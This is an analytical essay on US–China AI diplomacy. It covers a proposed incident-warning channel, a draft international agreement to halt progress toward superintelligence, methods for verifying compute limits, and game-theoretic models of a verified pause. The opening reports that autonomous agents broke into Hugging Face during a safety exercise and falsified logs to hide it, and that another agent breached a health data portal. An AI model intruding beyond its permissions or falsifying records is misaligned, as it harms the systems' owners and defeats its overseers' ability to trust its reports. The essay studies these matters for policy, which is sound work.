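Incidents in 2026 gave both governments a reason to want a channel. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA cites both as examples of what the channel might cover. If such an agent entered a Chinese network, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack.

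Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that such unauthorized access is a likely trigger for a warning. Each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, since officials cannot pass on warnings that companies have not given them. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo also thinks the channel would need technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions.

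Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If either affected systems such as nuclear command and control, she says, both countries' leaders should hear about it quickly. Her colleague Kyle Chan expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

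Neither expects the dialogue to settle the larger rivalry. Sisson did not predict a breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. On this view, a first exchange about recent incidents and safety practices would be a fair start. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University also prioritizes discussing risk, including what each country can do within its own system. This modest technical approach resembles the small agreements Larson recommended.

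Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more doubtful. He thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He still sees some value in the dialogue as a way for the two governments to understand the risks and build confidence.

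McGuire explains why a state that hopes to catch up resists limits, and Tong Zhao explains why a weaker state suspects them. Together, their arguments suggest that China would be especially reluctant to accept a freeze at current levels, because that would preserve its disadvantage. Japan did accept an inferior naval ratio in 1922, but it would have done worse in an unlimited race, and China may not expect to do worse in an unlimited AI race.

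The Chinese security analyst Liu Chong has argued for a minimum framework that would last even while the rivalry continued. Neither government would have to give up hope of winning, but the framework would have to be limited to dangers that both want to avoid regardless of who is ahead, such as an accident that one side mistakes for an attack. The difficulty is keeping it separate from the two governments' other disputes, which they failed to do in 2022 and 2024.

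### What each explanation predicts for the channel

If beliefs decide whether cooperation lasts, the channel should be fairly robust at first, because a state loses little by giving honest warnings to a silent partner. Suppose its payoff in that case is 1.8, with the other payoffs as in the earlier illustration (R is 4, T is 3 and P is 2). The trust threshold is then only about 0.17. It rises to 0.60 if the warnings reveal enough about the state's laboratories to lower that payoff to 0.5. This is the transparency–security trade-off again, and Triolo likewise says that the channel's durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

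Either government could still lose trust in the other and end the channel if it discovered that the other had kept quiet about a serious incident. How much trust it would lose depends on whether companies must report incidents to their own government. Suppose Washington puts the chance that Beijing is trustworthy at 0.7, and thinks an untrustworthy government would fail to warn it in 80 percent of cases. If Chinese companies need not report incidents, even a trustworthy government might fail to warn half the time because it did not know. One missed warning then lowers Washington's estimate to about 0.59. If reporting rules cut that failure rate to 10 percent, one missed warning lowers the estimate to about 0.23. Better reporting would therefore make the channel more useful, but it would also make each missed warning more damaging to trust.

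The power explanation instead predicts that the channel will survive as long as it remains narrow in scope. An exchange of warnings does not limit what either country can build, so a change in the American lead gives neither much reason to leave. Such a change would matter if the talks moved on to limits on frontier AI. China might then refuse a limit because it expects to catch up, and the United States might refuse because a limit would hold it back more than it would China. Either might also accept and leave later, once the balance of power had shifted.

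Sharing test methods falls between a warning and a limit. A method for detecting dangerous behaviour could help a rival make its models safer, and in some cases more capable. A side that thought it was giving away more than it received would have a reason to stop, even if its trust in the other had not changed.

Issue linkage predicts that the talks will stop suddenly after a quarrel about Taiwan or chips, without either side complaining about how the other used the channel, and quietly resume some months later. Judging by the record since 2022, this is the most likely way for them to end. Holding the talks within the trade consultations may increase the risk, because the officials who would run the AI dialogue are also bargaining over tariffs and minerals. It may also protect the talks somewhat, since neither government wants to lose the trade truce. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump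 as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's leaders valued their relationship with Trump partly as a way to slow further export controls.

The events of November fit that second possibility. The new chip rule might have provoked Beijing into canceling a meeting, but Xi welcomed Trump at the airport and repeated the promise to cooperate on AI. His ministries threatened retaliation over trade instead. This was only a few days' evidence, and China had a lot to lose by spoiling a summit it was hosting.

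Domestic politics could also end the dialogue, even if the two countries do not quarrel. The Geneva format ended with the change of American president in 2025, and the new format depends heavily on two leaders. Trump, who has about two years left in office, told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". His administration was also divided over chips, and Bessent had said publicly that the Commerce Department's delays in restricting some exports frustrated him.

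The Taiwanese report dated the AI round to 27 November, the same day that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire. The wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

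## Proposals for verifying an AI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task), possibly for decades. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants to prevent superintelligence until developers know how to control it. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor China is yet willing to sign. The draft is a good test of what verification could do because it demands far more than anything the two governments have discussed. Their 2026 dialogue does not limit what either country can build.

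### What the draft would limit

Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform, and the draft sets its limits in the same unit. The last column of the table shows how long a run of each size would take on sixteen Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, at the speed assumed in the draft.

| Limit | Rule for larger runs | Time on 16 H100s |
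|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Developers must report the run and get approval first | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Banned, if the run adds training to a model older than the agreement | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | 2 years |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation as the general ban would allow, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. Scher and colleagues would rather restrict what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they set the limit low to leave a margin for error.

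One proposal would let people keep at most 16 H100s together outside a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few hobbyists own that many. Someone trying to cheat with them would need two years to reach the banned level.

Better algorithms would soon weaken these limits, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. On that trend, three years after signing, sixteen chips could do in under a month what would have taken them two years at signing. So the draft also restricts research into more efficient training, training spread over many small sites, and faster AI chips. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would be exempt.

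### Two governments checking separately

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only when they agreed. Below it, a technical body would collect declarations, keep registers and propose new rules, and either government could veto its decisions.

Each government would run its own verification programme with its own intelligence services, and neither would have to accept the technical body's conclusions. The technical body would have to pass on everything relevant it learned, unfiltered. For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the code in writing. This arrangement is closer to New START, under which each side judged the other's compliance for itself, than to the UN inspections in Iraq.

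If a government had credible evidence of a secret site, it could request a challenge inspection. The host would have 24 hours to open the site, and each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but in Coe and Vaynman's model a refusal is poor evidence of guilt.

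### How the checks would work

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm both that declared chips are doing what their owner claims and that no large group of undeclared chips exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers many of the same topics and concludes that most methods need years of research before they can be used, although inspectors with enough access could often take the place of missing technology.

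The main secret at risk is a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model.

| Method | What it could detect | What else it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and counts | Declared chips that go missing | Where a country keeps its computing power | Usable now |
| Satellite images and outside estimates of power use | Large undeclared data centres | Little that intelligence services do not already collect | Usable now for the largest sites |
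| Inspectors and cameras on site | Chips that move, or run when they should be off | Site security and other work nearby | Usable now |
| Re-running samples of declared work | False reports of what chips computed | Weights, code and data, unless the checking computers are secure | Needs development |
| Limits on data links between chips | Equipment connected for large training runs | Little about the work itself | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
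| Security features in chips, or devices attached to them | Most banned uses of those chips | Potentially everything the chip does | Needs development |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Whatever else the person knows | Usable now, but of unknown effectiveness |

**Counting chips.** Within 120 days, each government would submit a register of every cluster above the limit, listing the location, type and number of its chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would then count the chips and install cameras to check that they stayed in place.

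New chips would enter the register at the factory. This is feasible because Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. But China's chip industry is growing, and the draft would work there only if Beijing let inspectors into its factories. Chips sold before the agreement are a harder problem, since a government could leave some of them out of its first declaration.

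**Detecting sites from outside.** Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and electricity demand. Intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be very hard to find. On their assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 H100s could complete a banned training run in about 12 days, so a cluster that satellites might miss could break the agreement.

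Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to other checks. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, partly because newer training methods may let many small sites work together as one.

Inspectors on site can confirm that chips are present or switched off, but they cannot see what a running chip is computing. The draft would make owners switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. At sensitive sites, such as military data centres, it would allow less physical access and rely more on automatic monitoring. This would protect secrets, but a rival would most suspect cheating at those sites.

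**Checking the computation.** Under one proposal, the owner of the chips declares every job they have run. Inspectors choose some of these jobs and repeat them on a separate computer that both governments trust. If the results match, the declaration was accurate for those jobs. Inspectors then use power meters and other sensors to compare the total declared work with what the site could have done. If the two agree, no capacity was left for a secret training run.

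The margin for error is small. If inspectors could account for 95 percent of the work at a site with 10,000 H100s, the other 5 percent would be equivalent to 500 chips, enough for a banned run in about 23 days. The two governments would also have to build a computer that neither could tamper with, which Scher and Thiergart consider very difficult. They doubt that power readings alone could tell kinds of work apart if a well-resourced state tried to disguise them.

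A simpler method is to restrict the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a link to the outside that is fast enough for text but too slow for the updates that training requires. Inspectors would not need to see any code, so this method seems to reveal the least information. However, the draft's ceiling is low enough that a single group of 128 H100s could finish a banned training run in about three months. The groups would have to be smaller, or inspectors would need another check.

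Security features built into chips could eventually give the most precise evidence, by keeping a tamper-proof record of the chips' activity. Each government would then have to trust whoever made the chips. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop a version that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state. Devices attached to existing chips might be ready sooner, since Scher and Thiergart estimate that one design would need less than two years of development and testing. Some versions would also let the Council switch chips off remotely. A rival that gained control of such a switch could disable a large part of another country's computing power.

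**Asking people.** A secret project needs staff, and any of them might report it. The draft would require governments to protect informants from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but the programmes' success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Hussein Kamil's defection from Iraq shows how much one informant can reveal, but inspectors could not have planned for it.

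### What the draft would give away

The draft promises to protect commercial and military secrets, but some of its other rules would weaken that protection. A developer would have to show the technical body all the code and data for any training run above 10²² FLOP, and hand over the model on request. The technical body would have to give the US and Chinese governments all information relevant to compliance. As written, these rules could give either government a model built by a company in the other country. The damage would be limited because approved models would be small by 2025 standards, but inspectors might still learn training methods that work at any size.

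The register of sites creates a military risk. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in keeping chips in a few known places, where they are easier to disable if a government persistently breaks the agreement. A government that intends to comply might still see the register as a list of targets. The largest data centres are already publicly known, so the register would reveal most about smaller and military sites. The same trade-off between transparency and security made inspections so dangerous for Saddam Hussein, though data centre inspections are unlikely to bring down the American or Chinese government.

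### AI as a dual-use technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why this trade-off is severe for some technologies and mild for others. It attributes the difference to how easily observers can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need more access if the uses look alike, and each inspection risks exposing secrets unrelated to the agreement if the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time.

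| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles since 1970: states agreed limits fairly easily | Warships: states relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

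Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons fall in this corner, and talks on banning them failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon. Inspections might have settled such questions, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could expose too much about other American systems. The one major agreement in this corner, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

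They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. The purpose of a military AI system may be visible only in its code, and the same methods will be used in so many weapons and products that governments will be reluctant to let a rival examine them. They make this forecast in their conclusion, and AI was not one of the cases they studied. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, partly because states have had little reason to limit them. The lack of past agreements on such technologies is therefore weak evidence about AI, whose dangers might give governments a stronger reason to limit it.

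The draft avoids part of the problem by banning training runs according to size, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would not need to tell a military model from a civilian one, much as INF Treaty inspectors did not need to tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones, because the treaty banned both. AI inspectors would still have to tell training from ordinary use, and the data centres would still hold other secrets. The exemptions would also bring back the original difficulty, because someone would have to decide whether a large model said to be for self-driving cars was only for that purpose.

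States can sometimes make a technology's military and civilian uses easier to tell apart. A proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964 partly because the same rockets and launch sites were used for both warheads and space missions. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos and building different rockets for space, and the dual-use problem largely disappeared. Scher and Thiergart want governments to begin early on developing chips that can run AI models but cannot train them. Such chips might make AI easier to classify too.

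Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. The understanding Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, on keeping people involved in military decisions, is one such rule. These rules require less inspection, but a violation may be discovered only after it has caused damage.

### Can governments count and cap AI?

Some critics reject the whole approach. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI is a general-purpose industrial capability, so treating it as a weapon that governments can count and cap is a category error. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, and nothing that an inspector could count would change. In their view, countries really compete over chips, factories, electricity and skilled people, and inspections cannot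 control these. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section of their article that makes this case, from one author's conversation with it.)

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the main reason to think governments can count at least one of these inputs. Training a leading model takes huge, expensive sites and a steady supply of chips from very few companies. Each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield accepts that the argument would weaken if larger training runs stopped producing better models, if algorithms became much more efficient, or if developers could spread training over many sites.

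Dodge and Hochberg partly rely on the same fact. They want the United States to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment, which is possible only if officials can track them. They also describe how poorly officials track them now. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Such leaks matter less for an export ban, which can slow a rival even if some chips get through, than for a treaty, which a few thousand missing chips could seriously violate.

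Counting chips also does not show whether a model is dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, they used radiation detectors to distinguish the banned SS-20 from a permitted missile that looked the same from the outside. No comparable instrument can show in advance what harm an AI model might do. The draft measures computation as the best available substitute.

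That substitute does not cover existing models, which the draft would let people go on using. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that such use would not obviously speed up progress towards superintelligence. Models have improved since then. According to Dodge and Hochberg, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. An agreement signed now would probably have to require monitoring of how people use models as well as how developers train them, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult that would be.

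### How far verification can replace trust

Verification reduces how much a government has to trust its rival about activity it cannot see. Each government would still have to trust the evidence and the hardware that produces it, including sensors the other side might have tampered with and chips made by a foreign company.

Verification offers much less protection once an agreement ends. The draft would leave existing chips in place so that people could keep using safe AI, but a government that openly withdrew would have those chips ready to use. On the drafters' assumptions about speed, a site with 100,000 H100s could reach the banned level in about three hours and 100 times that level in 12 days. The time to respond could therefore be very short, although nobody knows how much computation a superintelligent system would need, or therefore how close a breakout would be. The draft gives an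 accused government 36 hours just to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying all AI chips and closing the factories. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because too many benefits would be lost, and they think monitoring and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough. Enforcement could range from sanctions to disrupting a rival's AI projects. It might work against a small state, but the United States and China would each be threatening a nuclear power.

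The draft addresses one form of the commitment problem, in which a country joins, builds up a large chip industry while it benefits from the agreement, and then leaves in a much stronger position. The Council would therefore have to approve sales of chipmaking equipment, based partly on the risk that the buyer might withdraw. It could also cap the number of new chips made each year. Inspectors could confirm that both sides were keeping these limits, but could not determine whether either government would still want them in ten years.

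### If China did most of the watching

The draft would give the two governments equal rights, but Chinese inspectors would have far more to examine because the United States has much more AI computing power than China. The arrangement would be fully one-sided if China watched American developers closely while the United States had only its own intelligence about China.

Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing would welcome such controls. They argue that China gains from slowing everyone else because it is behind, and that it would cheat while American courts held American companies to the rules. One-sided monitoring would not prevent this cheating, and it would also let China learn from the country in the lead.

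The United States might still accept verification for its own reasons. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposed form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating AI. If Beijing was considering sabotage, Washington might want to prove that it was not trying to dominate AI. West Germany faced a similar choice in 1967. According to Vaynman and Volpe, its officials feared that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections could make an attack less likely by assuring Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. However, West Germany could keep its nuclear plants separate from most other industry, which the United States could not do with AI.

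The payoffs used earlier for the trust threshold (R is 4, T is 3 and P is 2) show how fragile a one-sided arrangement could be. Suppose monitoring raises China's payoff from being cheated (S) to 1.5. China then needs only a 0.33 chance that the United States will hold back. Monitoring doesn't protect the United States in this way, but Chinese cheating would hurt it less because of its lead. If the lead puts its own S at 1.2, the United States needs a 0.44 chance that China will hold back. An American government that put that chance at 0.5 would therefore stay in the agreement.

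Suppose China catches up, perhaps with the help of what its inspectors have learned, and the American S falls to 0.5. The United States would then need a chance of 0.60, and it would leave even though its opinion of China had not changed. Narrow evidence, such as proof that chips are switched off or have only slow links, would slow this process because it reveals little about American methods. But a shared limit on training would still erode the American advantage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead.

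## A verified pause in frontier AI development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft might halt AI development for decades. A pause with a fixed end would require less of both governments, but each would still need time to respond if the other cheated. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time they would have and how quickly it would shrink, using Plan A, a proposal for a five-year US–China pause, as its test case.

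### Plan A

Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments agree in 2029 not to race. They let AI develop until it matches top human experts in 2035, then pause frontier development until 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers make their research transparent. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Software in the chips would eventually let either government stop them from working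 at any time. A secret advance would therefore probably need undeclared chips.

Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development have criticized the plan because they reject the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. Gan asks a narrower question, which is whether the two governments can keep the pause going for five years even if both want it.

### How a follower catches up

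Gan's model has a leader and a follower, which need not be the United States and China. Capability runs from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader would cover this distance in 18 months. The follower starts six months behind and has two sources of progress, its own research and diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. If F is the leader's capability and B the follower's, the follower progresses at the rate

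dB/dt = a·e^(γt)·φ(B)/φ(0) + δ·max(F − B, 0)

The first term is the follower's own research. Its starting speed is a, and e^(γt) is the growth in research capacity as the follower installs more compute. The ratio φ(B)/φ(0) is the boost that better AI models give to AI research. The second term is diffusion, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month.

In Gan's example, diffusion closes about 11 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first. It fades as the gap narrows, because the follower has less left to copy. If the leader stops, the follower therefore slows down as it approaches. With a constant research speed a and a starting gap G, it would draw level after

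T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

In the example, the follower would take about 12 months to catch up with a leader that paused alone, which is twice the follower's original lag.

If both sides pause, the gap stays the same, but compute still grows because both countries keep installing chips to serve customers. In the example, compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the speed of research, so potential research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts a secret programme later in the pause therefore closes the gap faster. Its catch-up time falls to 8.61 months if it starts after one year and 5.74 months if it starts after two.

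The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme. Gan's main example assumes that the leader can restart immediately.

### What deterrence costs

Each government chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. In the notation used earlier for the trust threshold, each gets R = 2.5 if both pause, T = 3.2 if it advances while the other pauses, P = 1.0 if both advance, and S = 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances.

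Gan calculates these payoffs from made-up values. Survival is worth 1 to each government, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both advance. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each government, and a race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.

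Because T is larger than R, either government would cheat if nobody was watching. Monitoring discovers a secret advance at an average rate of m findings per month, so the chance of a finding within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If the finding comes in time, the other side restarts and the cheater gets only P. Otherwise the cheater gets T. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

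R ≥ e^(−mw)·T + (1 − e^(−mw))·P

Solving for m gives the deterrence bound:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − P)/(R − P)]

Each government also pays ηm for the monitoring, where η is the cost per unit. It will refuse if this exceeds R − P, its gain from cooperating instead of racing. This gives the participation bound:

m ≤ (R − P)/η

An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring satisfies both bounds for both governments. In the example, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, and η is 27, so neither government will accept more than 0.0556 findings per month. The response window must then be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

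| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Gain from cooperating | Is the pause supportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the two governments could still deter cheating, but the burden of doing so would outweigh their gains from the pause.

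The minimum level of monitoring also deters cheating with only a 32 percent chance of discovering it within the window. A government tempted to cheat complies because it would do no better by cheating than by cooperating. A 90 percent chance of catching a breakout in time would require about six times as much monitoring, even at the start. That would reduce the monitoring government's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times its gain from cooperating.

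### What would make the pause last longer

| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |

In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, the agreement still holds at month 31.8 because only about four months remain, so the leader will restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the leader would need a window of nearly 14 months but has only 12, so the two governments could not begin the pause.

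Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk used in the game raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Both governments are then willing to pay more for monitoring and have less reason to cheat. Inspectors would have to verify the safety research too, but the benefit remains unless doing so raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

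The growth of compute matters as much as the cost of monitoring. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the pause would be supportable only until month 10.9. Gan takes this growth as given. A limit on new chips, which the institute's draft treaty would allow, should slow the decline of the response window, and a complete freeze on compute should stop it. But people would then lose some of the benefit of existing AI models.

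### Rivals with similar resources

A pause is harder to sustain when the follower has more compute of its own. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either side would pay for. But if monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months and the two governments could at least begin a pause.

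Gan's main example may be optimistic about a follower with China's resources. The follower in that example does only as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow, while Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that China had about a fifth as much AI supercomputing capacity as the United States. The closest case in Gan's paper is a follower whose own research runs at 42 percent of the leader's speed, which takes about 18 percent of the leader's compute by the model's formula. In that case, the catch-up time starts at 7.6 months, and the pause is supportable only until month 2.5. The comparison is rough, and the balance of compute could be very different by 2035.

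Gan also considers two countries with equal capability. If one of them secretly advances, it is ahead immediately, so whether a pause can be supported depends mainly on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, the pause is supportable until month 12.4, but if it takes only six months, no pause is possible.

### Why this is a power shift

By month 24 the agreement is no longer worthwhile, because the follower can now close the visible capability gap more quickly, and a breakout is therefore more likely to succeed before the leader can respond. The gap itself is the same size as at the start, and the four payoffs and each side's intentions are also unchanged. Neither government thinks worse of the other.

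Greater trust would not extend the pause. Both governments would rather cheat while the other complies (T) than have both comply (R), so both are untrustworthy in Kydd's sense, and each knows this about the other. They comply for a time, but only because cheating has a lower expected payoff than complying.

The result differs from Powell's commitment problem, which inspections cannot solve. In Gan's model, the difficulty is that catching a breakout in time becomes more expensive, so cheaper inspections can delay the failure.

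A pause that meets Gan's conditions could survive, but whether it does also depends on what each government expects the other to do. If each expects the other to advance, advancing is the better choice for both, even in the first month.

### Limits of the example

The dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Gan took the follower's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements and had no evidence on how governments value survival or control. The pause in the example also lasts three years instead of Plan A's five, and it begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, well before the expert level at which Plan A would stop. A longer pause might not change the result much. When Gan extended the pause to six years in a version with slower AI progress, it was still supportable only until about month 19.

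The model calculates how long the leader has to answer a breakout by the follower, but it assumes that the follower has 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader at any point in the pause. If the follower's window also shrinks as compute grows, the last supportable month could fall from 18.9 to 12.4.

Gan also assumes that a government loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it. But in the simulation, a leader that waits out the full pause while the follower advances still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. The example therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it before the leader recovered. Otherwise, the follower would have little reason to break out.

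Whether a pause can hold also depends on the assumed risks. The AI Futures Project's scenario is much more dangerous than the game, and in Gan's simulation of it, a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. A leader facing that risk would rather let a cheater advance than restart and join a race, so its threat to restart is not credible at first. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less deadly, and the pause can then be sustained only until month 10.4.

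In this model, monitoring requires only money and effort, so being monitored does not weaken a country. This leaves out the transparency–security trade-off. Plan A would make research transparent, and inspectors might learn how the leader trains its AI models. Gan's calculation holds the gap between leader and follower fixed, but the follower could then narrow it during the pause even if it kept to the terms, which would shorten the response window further.

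### False alarms and new leaders

In Gan's model, each government knows the other's payoffs, and every finding of cheating is true. The model therefore cannot show how doubt about a rival would affect a pause, but its payoffs allow some rough inferences.

Suppose inspectors sometimes report cheating that has not happened. If a government restarts development after a false report and its rival responds by racing, it gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of 2.5. If it ignores a true report, it gets 0.6 instead of 1.0. It should therefore restart only if it is at least 79 percent sure that the report is true.

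After a report of cheating, how sure a government is that its rival cheated depends on how much it trusted that rival beforehand. Suppose a real breakout leads to a report 32 percent of the time, and a compliant rival causes a false one 5 percent of the time. A government that had put the chance of cheating at 10 percent would raise it to about 42 percent and keep waiting, while one that had put it at 50 percent would raise it to about 86 percent and restart development. The same report could end a pause between suspicious governments but not between trusting ones. However, a rival that expected reports of its cheating to be ignored would have less to fear from cheating, so trust could weaken deterrence.

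The governments could investigate before acting, but investigating would use up part of the response window. In Gan's example, a one-month delay brings the last supportable month forward from 18.9 to 14.8.

A change of political leader in the follower country could have a similar effect. Suppose the new leader values strategic control at 6 instead of 4. If both governments knew this, the pause would stop being supportable before month 6, because the follower would be more tempted by a breakout.

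More likely, the other government would be unsure what the new leader wanted. Suppose it has the budget for only enough monitoring to have deterred the previous leader. For funding another round of monitoring to be better than racing, it would need to be about 83 percent sure by month 12 that the new leader would comply, and about 98 percent sure by month 18. Growing compute raises the trust threshold in this case, so a change of leader that the pause could survive in its first year might end it six months later.

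### Models of the race itself

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study what rivals know about each other's capabilities when there is no agreement. In their model, two states race to build a dangerous technology, and each can go faster by spending less on safety. A state's performance, k, is its research capability minus its investment in safety. The first state wins with probability

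1/(1 + e^(−d(k₁ − k₂)))

Here d is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if d is 5 and a 99 percent chance if d is 50. The less the winner has invested in safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both states.

Knowing a rival's capability can make this race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut back on safety to get ahead when they learn they are close. In one example, openness is safer than secrecy when d is below about 6 and more dangerous when d is above that.

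Secrecy can also mislead a state into racing. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's production of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

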